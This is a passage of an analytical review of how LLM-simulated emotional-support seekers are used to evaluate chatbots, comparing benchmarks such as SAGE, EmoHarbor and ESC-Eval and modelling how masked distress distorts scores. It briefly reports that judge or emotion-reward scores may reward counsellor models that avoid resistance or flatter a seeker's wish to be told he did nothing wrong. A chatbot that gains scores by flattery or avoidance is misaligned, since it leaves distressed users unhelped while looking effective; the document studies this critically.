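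The worst-case results need more caution, because part of the fall is built in. At each turn there is a probability of 0.3 that the controller must make the seeker's emotion worse. The researchers gave it a ladder of emotions for this, running from neutral or curious through disappointed and angry to disgusted and grief-stricken. If the draws are independent, the chance that a seeker gets through ten turns without a forced decline is

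$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03.$$

A good reply can improve the seeker's mood at other turns, but it cannot prevent the next forced decline. The instructions also require the controller to blame each forced decline on the supporter's last reply, even an excellent one, for example by saying that the seeker felt misunderstood or ignored. The judge model then reads a complaint that the supporter may not deserve.

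The judge model may receive more than the seeker's complaint. The Chinese version of one of its prompts, which covers four of the rated qualities, describes the seeker's turns as containing both his words and a description of his emotion. If the researchers rated mood improvement from the same material, the forced decline directly affected the score.

Yang and colleagues also added each component separately to the average-case seeker, with SoulChat2.0, another specialised system, as the supporter.

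| Added to the average-case seeker | Mood improvement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.24 |
| Limited self-disclosure | 2.92 |
| Terse or vague expression | 2.06 |
| Low engagement | 1.92 |
| Resistance | 1.90 |
| Emotion controller | 1.10 |
| All five | 1.02 |

The emotion controller alone accounts for almost all of the fall. Running it with the probability of forced decline set to zero would show how much of the fall comes from forcing the decline and how much comes from giving the seeker an emotion that can change.

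Limiting self-disclosure, by contrast, makes little difference. A seeker can reveal little and still look comforted at the end of the conversation, which supports treating openness and ease of comfort as separate faults. But the simulator may not have held back very much. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models Heo and colleagues tested, scored only 0.27 for matching a requested level of self-disclosure. The two studies used different prompts and languages, so this score is a reason to doubt that the instruction worked, but it doesn't prove that it failed.

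### Harder than the counsellors' own seekers

The counsellors' ratings are a rough check on how hard a difficult seeker should be to comfort. Yang and colleagues had the counsellors rate mood improvement on the same scale that the judge model later used.

| Supporter | Average-case simulator | Counsellors as difficult seekers | Worst-case simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 4.04 | 3.67 | 1.14 |
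| SoulChat2.0 | 3.24 | 3.00 | 1.02 |
| SimPsybot_q | 3.20 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| EmoLLM | 2.70 | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| Mean of all eight systems | 2.27 | 2.38 | 1.03 |

When counsellors played difficult seekers, their ratings were on average close to those for the average-case simulator and far above those for the worst-case one. EmoLLM did better with the counsellors than with the average-case simulator.

Yang and colleagues are right to treat these ratings as descriptive. Only three counsellors rated each system, and they rated conversations they had taken part in, whereas the judge model read transcripts. Professional role-players may also be more generous than people with real problems. Still, the ratings do not support the idea that a difficult seeker's mood should almost never improve, and the worst-case simulator probably makes seekers too hard to comfort.

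Nearly every system scores close to 1 for mood with worst-case seekers, so these scores are of little use for ranking the systems. The rank correlation between the judge model's mood scores and the counsellors' was 0.09, which Yang and colleagues attribute to so many scores being near the bottom of the scale. The systems still differed on other qualities. For adapting its strategy with worst-case seekers, GPT-5.4 scored 3.02 and SoulChat2.0 scored 1.22.

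The emotion controller gives the simulator an inner state, so its seekers could in principle mask their feelings. Yang and colleagues ruled this out with the prompt instruction "Your response should match your emotional state and emotion plan", which keeps the gap $G$ at zero. Their simulator fixes the problem of seekers being comforted too easily, but its seekers still cannot hide their distress.

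### What supporters and professionals noticed

People who talk to simulated seekers, or watch others do it, make similar complaints. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) studied SimClient, a simulated client that runs on GPT-4o. Twelve trained peer supporters in Singapore, volunteers who offer emotional support without a professional licence, chatted with it for an average of about half an hour each. Six mental health professionals then reviewed recordings of the chats.

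Seven of the peer supporters recognised SimClient's worries, such as stress about studies and loneliness, from their own experience. Four found its manner too fluent and controlled, and one said, "Real people don't speak in paragraphs". Two thought it unusually cooperative or stable for someone in distress.

The professionals were harsher. A clinical psychologist called SimClient "too helpful" and implausibly easy to calm. A counsellor noticed that it asked for help outright and took the first suggestion with little resistance. The counsellor did not believe that a person in real distress would be "positive and happy" within 11 minutes. SimClient sometimes even asked the peer supporter how they were doing.

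Not everyone shared these complaints: a medical social worker found SimClient's interest in practical next steps realistic. The professionals' ratings of SimClient also barely correlated with those of the supporters who had talked to it. Because the panels were so small, the complaints help describe what feels wrong but are weak evidence of how common those problems are.

One of the professionals suspected that a peer supporter had mistaken SimClient's agreement for real progress and overlooked possible people-pleasing. That would be a sensible worry about a human client, and a supporter could look into it by asking again or meeting the client the next week. But Sim and colleagues computed SimClient's displayed emotions from the emotional intent of each message, so there was no separate feeling that its agreement could conceal. A reader of the transcript could not tell whether a compliant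 reply came from a person masking distress or a simulator that was easily comforted.

### Simulated patients who stay too calm

Some evidence contradicts the claim that simulated seekers display all their feelings. In *EmoPatient*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied simulated patients for training doctors in palliative care, which aims to relieve the suffering of people with serious illness. They found that ordinary simulators show too little emotion.

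In one study, researchers built 20 simulated patients with advanced cancer from anonymised hospital records. GPT-4o-mini, playing the doctor, discussed the prognosis with them for 15 turns. A judge model then rated four reactions from 1 (absent) to 5 (dominating the conversation). With a baseline simulator that received only the patient's description and the conversation so far, fear scored between 3.3 and 4.0, depending on the model playing the patient. Emotional breakdown scored between 1.05 and 2.7.

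These patients say they are frightened, but in orderly sentences, and they rarely lose their composure. This fits the complaints about SimClient, which one professional found too reliant on terms like "anxiety". Seekers in both simulators seem to name their emotions more readily than they show them in how they talk, so a simulated seeker can be both too open and too composed.

The baseline patient has no inner state, so this composure is not masking. Wu and colleagues improved on the baseline by adding a second model that sets the strength of the patient's emotion and how well the patient keeps control, each from 1 to 5, before each reply. They define strength by how strongly the patient expresses the emotion. Their example of the lowest strength is "Okay. I understand. What happens next?", but a terrified patient who is trying to hold himself together might say the same words.

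The evidence that the baseline is too calm also has limits. Wu and colleagues' scale gives higher scores for more shock and breakdown without comparing either to real patients, and no palliative care clinician rated the conversations. Some people do take terrible news quietly. The study shows that simulators do not default to dramatic distress, even when the situation would justify it.

### Why simulated seekers might behave this way

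Researchers have proposed several explanations for why simulated seekers talk so openly and are so easily comforted. They mostly state these as background without testing them, but some of their results provide indirect evidence about them.

Developers train chat models to be helpful and pleasant, and the models may stay that way when they play a person who needs help. Heo and colleagues write that existing simulators inherit a bias towards wordiness and cooperation from their underlying language models. SimClient asked its supporter how they were doing, which looks like an assistant's habit.

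The same supporter can score more than a point higher when a different model plays the seeker. Yang and colleagues kept SoulChat2.0 as the supporter and tried different models as the seeker. The percentages they report imply that the average-case seeker's mood improved by about 4.3 points with GPT-4o, 4.7 with Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and 3.2 with DeepSeek-V3.2. Training data also affects how much the seeker discloses: training on Heo and colleagues' Reddit conversations raised the Llama model's self-disclosure score from 0.14 to 0.40.

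Neither result isolates the effect of training for agreeableness, since these models differ in many other ways and the Llama model learned much else from the Reddit conversations. A better test would compare the same model before and after it is trained to be an assistant.

Training on data from real people may also make simulated seekers easy to comfort. ESC-Role was trained partly on ESConv, a dataset made up mainly of conversations in which the seeker reported feeling better. A simulator that imitates those seekers should seem to feel better as the conversation goes on, and ESC-Role's seekers do sound almost as positive as those from simulators that rely on prompts alone. It is plausible but untested that the training data causes this.

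**Profiles that explain the problem.** A profile usually explains someone's trouble from the outside, with an understanding that the person might need weeks to reach. One of Heo and colleagues' profiles describes a seeker who was not accepted into medical school. In the profile, an obsession with medicine keeps the seeker from looking for other work and leads to persistent distress and self-doubt. A simulator can state all this in its first message. Heo and colleagues observe that real people are often unsure what their problem is, and they think this helps explain why raters found ESC-Judge's more structured seekers less authentic.

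The explanation in the profile cannot fully account for how openly simulated seekers talk and how easily they are comforted. Heo and colleagues' own simulator starts from the same kind of summary, but its seekers are less articulate and less cheerful. Yang and colleagues' two kinds of seeker share their profiles but behave completely differently. The explanation probably affects openness more than ease of comfort. It should matter most for self-opacity, because a seeker who starts with a full account of his problem doesn't have to find words for it. A simple experiment could test this by comparing the same seekers with and without the explanation.

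Yang and colleagues argue that language models tend towards average, socially normal behaviour unless someone controls them. A language model learns what people are likely to write, and most people are fairly polite most of the time. This predicts that simulated seekers will be alike, and there is good evidence that they are. Heo and colleagues tried to correlate the engagement they requested with the engagement they got, but they could not compute a correlation for GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5 because one of the two never varied. The requested levels did vary, so these models must have produced equally engaged seekers every time.

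But averaging does not fully explain why simulated seekers are so easily comforted. If they simply behaved like an average person with a serious problem, some would feel about the same after a single chat. Instead, 49 of the 50 who talked to Claude-4.6-Sonnet got a perfect score for improvement. Agreeableness may explain why the seekers are so easy to please, while averaging explains why they are so alike.

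The counsellors in Yang and colleagues' study listed signs of high risk among the behaviours that make a seeker difficult, but the researchers left these signs out of the simulator. They attribute this to language models' safety controls and elsewhere mention ethical considerations. They did not measure how often a model refuses to play such a seeker, so it is unclear how much of the omission was due to the controls and how much to the researchers' own choice.

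Safety rules do not seem to stop models from simulating strong distress. Wu and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4's score for emotional breakdown from 2.44 to 4.27 just by adding a fixed description of how patients might react to bad news. The rules probably limit mainly the simulation of suicide and self-harm. This still seriously weakens a test of masking, because a simulator that omits suicidal thoughts also omits one of the strongest reasons seekers have to pretend to be better.

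## How support is scored from transcripts, questionnaires and inner states

How badly masking damages a test depends on where the score comes from. Researchers take it from the transcript, from a questionnaire the simulated seeker completes afterwards, or from the inner state the simulator maintains during the conversation.

### Rating the supporter's replies

ESC-Eval, the 2024 framework by Zhao and colleagues, scores what the supporter writes. GPT-4 extracted short profiles from seven datasets of support conversations and posts, and 2,801 remained after filtering. The team's trained role-player, ESC-Role, used 655 of the best profiles to talk to 14 models. Human raters gave the roughly 8,500 resulting conversations nearly 60,000 ratings for fluency, variety of expression, empathy, information, skill, human-likeness and overall preference, but none for whether the seeker felt better.

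ESC-Eval has some protection against feigned improvement, because raters can score the supporter's skill without believing the seeker's "thanks, I feel a lot better". But they still have to judge whether each reply suits what the seeker has said. If the man with the lease asks only about the paperwork, a friendly and accurate answer will look like good support, because nothing in the transcript shows what the supporter missed.

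Zhao and colleagues checked their simulator by asking people to compare its conversations with the originals, and people found the two hard to tell apart. This test compares only words, so a role-player could pass it without having any feelings to hide.

The team also had people play seekers from 20 ESConv conversations, talk to five models and rate the models. ESC-Eval's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.45 for overall quality but only 0.06 for empathy. Zhao and colleagues say the empathy correlation is low because most language models have learned to sound comforting, which leaves little difference to measure. Because the people were also acting, this comparison could not show whether the scores miss hidden distress.

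Because human ratings on this scale are expensive, the team trained a scoring model on them. It gave the same rating as the human raters about 71% of the time, compared with 32% to 36% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did worst on human-likeness and overall preference, where it matched the human rating in 1% to 3% of cases. The team suspects that it gave higher ratings to text resembling its own. Judge models have improved a great deal since then, but they may still have this bias.

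### Comparing two supporters

*ESC-Judge* (Madani and Srihari, 2025) has a judge model read two supporters' conversations with the same simulated seeker and decide which supporter did better. The rubric follows Clara Hill's stages of exploration, insight and action, with three dimensions for each. The model compares each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a change of verdict counts as a tie.

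A rubric like this can catch some suppression because one of its dimensions is whether the supporter encourages the seeker to express emotion. A supporter who changes the subject whenever the seeker mentions his breakup should score poorly on that dimension, even if the seeker sounds calm at the end. In such cases, rating the supporter's behavior works better than rating the seeker's final mood.

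The rubric helps less when the seeker masks distress from the start, because neither supporter has much emotion to respond to. The most relevant dimension is then "Assess Readiness for Insight", which rewards a supporter for noticing cues such as confusion or ambivalence and judging whether to probe deeper. The judge model did worst on this dimension. Two PhD-level annotators rated 100 pairs of conversations, and Madani and Srihari counted how often the judge model picked the same winner, leaving out ties. The judge agreed with the annotators in 91% of 79 comparisons on empathic understanding, but in only 58% of 71 on readiness for insight. With so few comparisons, the 58% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the judge may have done no better than chance.

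Madani and Srihari emphasise higher agreement rates of 86% for exploration, 83% for insight and 85% for action. They calculated these by combining the dimensions within each stage and again dropping ties, which left only 27 to 29 comparisons per stage. The rates for separate dimensions, 88%, 73% and 74%, are safer to rely on because they are based on 230 to 322 comparisons per stage.

Madani and Srihari's seekers have traits drawn at random from lists. "Easily reassured" is one of four ways of responding to the supporter, and "suppression" is one of three ways of soothing oneself, so some profiles describe a person who calms down quickly and others a person who pushes feelings away. The judge model receives only the transcripts and the definition of the dimension, not the profile, so it cannot tell the two kinds of seeker apart if both end by saying they feel calmer.

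### Does a smooth conversation mean good support?

A supporter can also keep the conversation pleasant by avoiding whatever upsets the seeker. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clients Stop Following* that judge models reward this. They tested 19 counsellor models: four general-purpose models, 11 specialised ones and four versions of their own system, STREAMS. Each model talked to simulated clients, some cooperative and some with beliefs about themselves and others that could trigger resistance. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored the conversations using PsychEval, a 2026 benchmark that combines several clinical scales.

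The general-purpose models scored highest on most of the scales. To find out why, Qin and colleagues labelled the counsellors' strategies and the clients' behaviour. The resistant clients cooperated with the general-purpose models in more than 70% of turns. The models mostly explained psychology or asked about the clients' experience, and seldom dealt with the resistance directly. Qin and colleagues conclude that the high scores reflect avoidance. They also found that mood scores were better with resistant clients than with cooperative ones, which they attribute to less exposure to negative content, not to therapeutic progress.

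If Qin and colleagues are right, the judge model gave higher scores to something very close to suppression, but their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. A counsellor who meets little resistance may be avoiding the problem, or may just be good at the job. They call GPT-5.4's rate of resistance, 26% of client turns, low and treat it as a sign of avoidance, yet they call the 23% for one version of STREAMS moderate and treat it as a sign of real engagement. Their case therefore depends on the strategy labels, and asking a resistant client about his experience isn't necessarily a way of avoiding it.

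Four licensed therapists also rated some of the conversations. Qin and colleagues write that these ratings contradict the judge model's, but the therapists did not rate any general-purpose model on its own, so their ratings cannot show that the judge model overrated GPT-5.4. Among the six systems they did rate, the therapists ranked the same version of STREAMS first as the judge model did on its scale of therapy skill.

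Avoidance by general-purpose models cannot fully explain the mood scores either, because 16 of the 19 counsellors, including all four versions of STREAMS, had better mood scores with resistant clients. These clients may have revealed less of what was wrong, leaving the judge model with less negative material to score. Qin and colleagues' symptom scores are consistent with this explanation.

### Asking the simulated client

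Real clients can be more honest on a form than in person. A client who politely told his therapist that the session helped can give it a low mark afterwards. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had simulated clients rate their sessions on questionnaires, because clients and therapists may see the same session differently.

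The ClientCAST method starts from 300 transcripts of counselling sessions in public videos. A language model turns each client into a profile covering the problem, the reason for coming, any of 61 symptoms and several personality traits. The simulated client talks to the chatbot and then fills in five questionnaires that psychologists use with real clients. The questionnaires cover the outcome of the session, the relationship with the therapist and the client's feelings.

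The weakness is that the simulated client has no record of its private feelings when it fills in the questionnaires. Its prompt contains the problem, the traits, the conversation and the questions, so it has to infer how it felt from the conversation, much as an outside judge model would. If it said "thanks, that helped" in the conversation, the prompt doesn't show whether that was true.

The profile contains one useful clue, since it describes the client as unwilling to express emotions. A model given this trait might discount his cheerful words. But a reserved client can feel fine or terrible, so the trait doesn't show how he feels.

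Simulated clients also tended to reproduce symptoms better than traits. Wang and colleagues extracted a new profile from each simulated conversation and compared it with the original. With GPT-3.5 playing the client, the F1 score was 0.90 for symptoms and 0.60 for traits. With Llama 3-70B, the scores were 0.85 and 0.78. Claude 3, however, did slightly better on traits than on symptoms. Resistance to the therapist was among the less consistent traits. These are old models, and newer ones may do better.

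The questionnaires separated high-quality counselling sessions from low-quality ones. This is evidence that the answers reflect how good the counselling looks, although they do not capture hidden feelings.

IPAEval, another framework from 2024, scores the client's symptoms from the conversation. PsychEval later combined both approaches, using scales for the client's view of the session and for mood, depression and other symptoms. The table shows some of Qin and colleagues' results with resistant clients. Higher scores are better for therapy skill and the session rating, and lower scores are better for depression.

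| Counsellor | Therapy skill | Client's session rating | Client's depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.33 | 9.34 | 3.40 |
| STREAMS, best version | 8.94 | 6.70 | 3.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 8.60 | 7.22 | 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.33 | 7.85 | 2.60 |
| Graph2Counsel | 5.83 | 5.41 | 1.91 |
| CPsyCounX | 3.23 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| PsyChat | 0.98 | 2.56 | 1.08 |

GPT-5.4's clients gave the best session ratings but also had the highest depression scores. PsyChat's clients rated their sessions very poorly but had few symptoms. This is probably because clients told a good counsellor more about what was wrong, and the judge model counted the symptoms they mentioned, rather than because good counselling made them more depressed. Resistant clients, who presumably revealed less, had lower depression scores than the other clients with 18 of the 19 counsellors, which fits this explanation.

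When symptoms are scored from a conversation, a seeker who masks his distress seems healthier than he is, and a supporter who persuades him to stop masking seems to have made him worse. Clinical questionnaires reduce this problem for people who answer honestly, because they ask about every symptom. But a model that fills one in from a transcript has to guess about any symptom the seeker never mentioned.

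### SAGE and its hidden emotion score

Scoring support by a simulated seeker's inner state removes the need to guess feelings from words. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this with a framework called SAGE. The simulator gives the seeker a private emotion score, and its value at the end of the conversation becomes the supporter's score.

A language model first writes a persona from three personality keywords, three sentences that the person might say to friends, and an age. It then writes a background story with a timeline, conflicts, failed solutions and the person's thoughts at each stage. The seeker also has an overall goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as getting practical advice, venting to someone who listens, or receiving sincere praise for something he did. The background includes rules for which kinds of reply raise or lower his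 emotion.

After each reply from the supporter, the simulator performs two steps. The first updates the emotion:

$$\langle e_t, h_t^{\text{emo}} \rangle = f_{\text{emo}}(S, c_{t-1}, e_{t-1}).$$

Here $S$ is the seeker's whole description together with the language model that plays him, $c_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, and $e_{t-1}$ is the previous emotion score, from 0 to 100. The model infers what the supporter meant, whether the reply fits the seeker's purpose and hidden intention, what the seeker is thinking, and how he feels about the reply. It then changes the score by between −10 and 10 points. The new score is $e_t$, and $h_t^{\text{emo}}$ is the reasoning that led to it.

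The second step writes the seeker's answer:

$$\langle a_t, h_t^{\text{reply}} \rangle = f_{\text{reply}}(S, c_{t-1}, e_t, h_t^{\text{emo}}).$$

The model generates reasoning, $h_t^{\text{reply}}$, about what attitude, aim and tone suit the seeker's emotion, and then writes the message $a_t$. The supporter sees only the message. If the score reaches 100, the seeker thanks the supporter and says goodbye, and if it falls below 10, he leaves. A seeker at 40 needs at least six good replies to reach 100. The supporter's result is the final score, $e_T$, averaged over 100 scenarios.

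SAGE keeps the seeker's score separate from his words, so he could say he felt better while his score stayed low, but the instructions leave little room for this. They describe the conversation as a heart-to-heart talk, in which people usually "open up and express their true thoughts and emotions". They also tie his manner to his score, so he gives positive feedback when it is high and negative feedback when it is low. He must conceal only his hidden intention, which is what he wants from the conversation.

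Zhang and colleagues define the score as a combination of emotion and participation, which represents whether the seeker enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it, so it doesn't quite measure felt distress. In one of their examples, a seeker with a score of 40 says that he has been going to many events but something always feels missing. GPT-4o gently asks what it might be, and his score rises to 50. He then says that the emptiness is obvious and that he feels "hollow inside". He sounds more distressed than before, even though he likes the conversation more.

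That may be realistic, since people often feel better when they feel understood while talking about something painful. But someone can enjoy a conversation and leave just as unhappy about their life. SAGE has no separate variable for that unhappiness, so it cannot distinguish this person from someone whose distress has eased.

The score may reward flattery in some scenarios. In 11 of the 100, the seeker believes he did nothing wrong and wants the supporter to agree. A supporter who agrees fits his hidden intention, whether or not he was at fault. This matters more when developers use simulated emotion as a reward in training, as RLVER does.

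### How Zhang and colleagues validated the score

Zhang and colleagues back the score with two correlations and a study with human annotators. For the first correlation, a judge model read the seeker's private thoughts and rated 12 statements from the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how well a client feels understood and valued by the helper. Across the supporters tested, these ratings correlated with the final emotion score at $r = 0.82$.

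DeepSeek-V3 completed the established psychological questionnaire as the judge model, with no input from a real client. It also played the seeker, and the thoughts it rated came from the same step that set the emotion score. For example, DeepSeek-V3 first writes that the seeker feels understood and then raises the score, so it naturally rates the relationship highly when it later reads those thoughts. The correlation between the questionnaire ratings and the emotion scores shows that the simulator's thoughts and numbers are coherent, which a useful simulator needs. However, the correlation would be just as high if both were wrong about people in the same way.

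For the second correlation ($r = 0.79$), DeepSeek-V3 read only the conversations and rated how natural, attentive and emotionally connected they were. This check is a little more independent because DeepSeek-V3 did not see the private thoughts, although it had written half of each conversation.

A high correlation here means that a reader of the transcript can predict a supporter's hidden score fairly well, which is partly a concern for a test of masking. If some seekers were masking their distress, and some supporters were better than others at getting past it, the hidden scores should differ from the impression the transcript gives.

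In the human study, four people each judged whether the seeker's emotion should rise or fall at 100 points in the conversations, given the same information as the simulator. They agreed with SAGE 85.3% of the time on average, and with one another 78.5% of the time. When they also saw SAGE's reasoning, they found it reasonable in 89.5% of cases.

The annotators were inferring how the seeker would react, just as the simulator was. They presumably saw the background story, including its rules about which replies would please him, so they may partly have been applying the same rules. They judged only the direction of the change, so a simulator that raised the score by 10 points would count as correct even if a person would have felt only slightly better.

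How impressive 85.3% is also depends on how often the score rose. Suppose that SAGE and the annotators each chose "rise" 80% of the time, but otherwise guessed at random. They would still agree in

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

of cases. If rises and falls were equally common, the figure would be 50%. Agreement of 85.3% is well above either, so SAGE's reactions are plausible to people who read about the situation. Whether they match the reactions of people who are actually in distress is a separate question, and one that this study could not answer, because none of the 100 reactions came from such a person.

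### The case for simulated feelings

Zhang and colleagues defend SAGE mainly on the grounds that the user's own reaction is the best evidence of whether a conversation helped. A judge model with a fixed rubric does not track the user's feelings from turn to turn, and it may give high marks to a sympathetic reply that the user would find useless. SAGE at least evaluates what the reply would mean to someone with that user's history and wishes, and it records its reasoning for researchers to inspect.

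They also point out that SAGE ranks models differently from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4.1 came second on their spring 2025 leaderboard but ninth on Arena. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 79.9, while Qwen2.5-72B scored only 19.1. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the ranking is dated, but it does show that SAGE measures something different from general popularity and separates models clearly.

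Another argument is that the ranking barely depends on which model plays the seeker. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Across ten supporters, the rank correlations between simulators ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. (Their appendix gives the lowest as above 0.91, which conflicts with their table.) This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who only wants to know which of two supporters is better.

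The scores were much less stable. The average supporter scored 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the seeker and 64.8 with GPT-4o, a difference larger than the gap between first and sixth place on the leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues' spot checks suggest this was because GPT-4o rewarded superficial reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave lower marks to generic comfort. So the choice of simulator partly determines how easily the seeker is comforted, even when the seeker has an inner state.

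Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because these models learned from much of the same text and all played the seeker from the same instructions. If those instructions make every seeker open about their feelings, the simulators can agree perfectly even though none of them represents people who hide their feelings.

### EmoHarbor's thinker, talker and evaluator

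In *EmoHarbor*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026) split the simulated seeker into three parts and compared their scores with those of real users. They argue that the same reply can help one person and annoy another. For example, "Don't be too hard on yourself" might encourage a resilient person after a failed presentation, but a perfectionist might feel that it belittles his sense of responsibility.

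The first part, the thinker, reads each reply and writes one to three short private sentences about how the seeker interprets it, what he feels and what he now wants from the conversation. The talker then writes what he says aloud. After the conversation, the evaluator reviews both the spoken words and the private thoughts and rates the supporter from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions, including empathy, problem resolution and mood improvement. The supporter never receives the private thoughts because the system keeps two separate memories.

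This design is well suited to detecting masking. The thinker could write "this isn't helping, I want to go" while the talker writes "thanks, that's really helpful". The evaluator would have both and could give the supporter a low mark, whereas a judge model with only the transcript would have no reason to.

Ye and colleagues instruct the talker to avoid "cooperative" and "performative" expressions, presumably to keep the seeker from being too agreeable, and they allow him to complain, argue or stay silent. But a polite lie is both cooperative and performative, so the instruction also discourages the seeker from pretending to feel better. The talker must stay true to the seeker's personality, which might still lead a shy or guarded seeker to hide some distress. In general, though, the design treats speech as a way to express private thoughts, not to hide them.

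EmoHarbor also treats an early end to the conversation as a sign that the supporter has failed. That would be the right interpretation if the seeker feigned improvement to get away, but it would be unfair to the supporter if he left because he really felt better.

### Comparing the scores with real users' ratings

To test their method, Ye and colleagues recruited 50 people with a personal problem to discuss. The participants talked to five chatbots for at least ten turns each, without knowing which was which, and then rated them. This produced 183 usable conversations. Four judge models rated the same conversations from the transcript alone, with the user's profile added, and with both the profile and simulated private thoughts added. The table shows how strongly the judges' ratings of mood improvement correlated with the users' own.

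| Judge model | Transcript | Profile added | Private thoughts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

This is better evidence than SAGE's validation because the people who talked to the chatbot rated their own mood. All four judge models did better with more information about the user. The profile helped more than the simulated thoughts for mood, but the thoughts helped more for problem resolution, where the average rose from 0.32 to 0.39 with the profile and to 0.52 with the thoughts.

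The judge model's mood ratings correlate with users' ratings at 0.61 at best, so they account for only about 37% of the variation in users' ratings ($0.61^2 \approx 0.37$). Ye and colleagues consider this reasonable for such a subjective judgement. A correlation of this size can help compare chatbots over many conversations, but it is far too low to establish how one particular person felt.

In this comparison, the thinker inferred users' private thoughts from the conversation, so it could only guess when a user typed "that's helpful" but thought the opposite. Part of the improvement may come from having a model reason about each turn before the judge model gives its rating, which could help even if many of the inferred thoughts were wrong. Collecting users' actual thoughts, as Jin and colleagues did for everyday tasks, would make it possible to test this.

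Ye and colleagues also selected people who were psychologically stable. This was a sensible precaution, but it leaves unclear how well the method works for the people most likely to hide their distress. The users might have been too polite in their ratings, although they had less reason to be polite to a chatbot than to a therapist.

EmoHarbor's results show that models with similar empathy scores can differ in how much they improve mood. In the English version of the benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 4.66 for empathy and 3.68 for mood improvement, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.67 and 4.06. A test that rated only empathy would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

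The choice of evaluator may have affected the ranking. Qwen3-235B, which Ye and colleagues used as the evaluator, narrowly came first in the Chinese benchmark, averaging 4.13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.12. They suggest that its training in Chinese may have helped. It may also have given higher scores to replies in its own style, as Zhao and colleagues suspected GPT-4 of doing. Using a different model as evaluator would help settle whether it did.

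### Tracking more than mood

SAGE's emotion score and many of the thinker's example thoughts concern the seeker's reaction to the reply. Ye and colleagues' examples include finding the reply too long, disliking bullet points and feeling cared for. These reactions are realistic and resemble the dissatisfaction that Jin and colleagues found in users' private notes. But they are closer to a customer's opinion of a service than to the distress that made the person seek help.

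A 2026 framework for red-teaming chatbots, or deliberately testing them for harmful behaviour, tracks a simulated seeker's hopelessness and self-efficacy, the belief that one can cope. These states can change separately from the seeker's opinion of the supporter. A seeker might find the supporter kind and feel calmer by the end, yet still believe that nothing in his life will change. If the simulator tracked only a single emotion score, this conversation would look like a success. Tracking hopelessness separately could at least show that it remained, though researchers would still need to check the values against people who feel hopeless.

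## When lowering expressed distress passes for relief

A small numerical model shows how a supporter who relieves nothing can outscore one who helps. Its numbers are an illustration, not data.

Put distress on a scale from 0 to 100. Let $d$ be felt distress and $m$ the number of points the seeker masks. Expressed distress is then

$$x = d - m,$$

except that it never falls below 0. Masking, $m$, is the earlier gap $G$ on a wider scale.

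### Two supporters and a seeker who goes quiet

In the earlier example of the man whose partner moved out, his conversations with both supporters start at $d = 70$ and $m = 0$. Supporter A, who stays on the subject, brings him down to $d = 45$, and he still hides nothing.

Whenever he returns to the breakup, Supporter B reassures him and moves on, so he starts to hide his distress. His felt distress stays at 70, but he now masks 45 points of it, so his expressed distress is only 25.

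A judge model that reads only the transcripts will rate B higher, because the man's expressed distress fell by 45 points with B and by 25 with A. But the distress he felt fell by 25 points with A and didn't fall with B.

To see when this happens in general, let $R$ be the fall in felt distress and $M$ the rise in masking during the conversation. As long as $x$ stays above 0,

$$\text{fall in } x = R + M.$$

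A transcript score therefore gives the supporter the same credit for a point of masking as for a point of relief. B outscores A whenever

$$M_B - M_A > R_A - R_B,$$

which here means $45 > 25$.

Some seekers would not mask their distress after B's reassurance, and nobody knows what share would. Suppose that a share $p$ mask 45 points, while the rest stay open and at 70. B's average fall is then $45p$, which exceeds A's 25 only if $p$ is above about 0.56. If $p$ is 0.3, A ranks higher, but B still scores 13.5 points, more than half of A's score, without having helped anyone. Masking can therefore inflate a supporter's score well before it changes a ranking.

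### Two simulators that cannot mask

Two kinds of simulator could replace the man. A candid simulator reacts as he does but reports its felt distress exactly, so its expressed distress is still 70 after B. An easily comforted simulator also reports exactly, but any reassurance lowers its felt distress, which drops to 20 after B. In this example, both simulators react to A as the man does.

| Seeker | Felt after A | Expressed after A | Felt after B | Expressed after B | Winner by transcript | Winner by felt distress |
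|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 45 | 45 | 70 | 25 | B | A |
| Candid simulator | 45 | 45 | 70 | 70 | A | A |
| Easily comforted simulator | 45 | 45 | 20 | 20 | B | B |

Neither simulator can hide distress, yet they give opposite rankings, so the two faults need different fixes. Scoring by felt distress corrects the result for the man, but not for the easily comforted simulator, whose inner state is itself wrong. That simulator must react differently to reassurance.

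After B, the man sounds like a 25 and the easily comforted simulator like a 20, so their transcripts would look much the same.

The candid simulator ranks A and B correctly, which may be enough for some purposes. But it never tests whether a supporter notices hidden distress. A third supporter, C, helps as well as A when a seeker talks openly but accepts "I'm fine" at face value. With the candid simulator, A and C both finish at 45 and look equally good.

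Suppose instead that the man is already masking when he arrives, with $d = 70$, $m = 45$ and $x = 25$. He asks only about the lease. A answers, then gently asks how he has been since the move, and he ends at $d = 45$ and $m = 0$. C explains the lease well but leaves him at $d = 70$. A now provides 25 points more real relief than C.

A transcript score also gets this case backwards. With A, the man's expressed distress rises from 25 to 45, so A appears to have made him 20 points worse, while C appears to have done no harm.

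### When an inner state tells relief from silence

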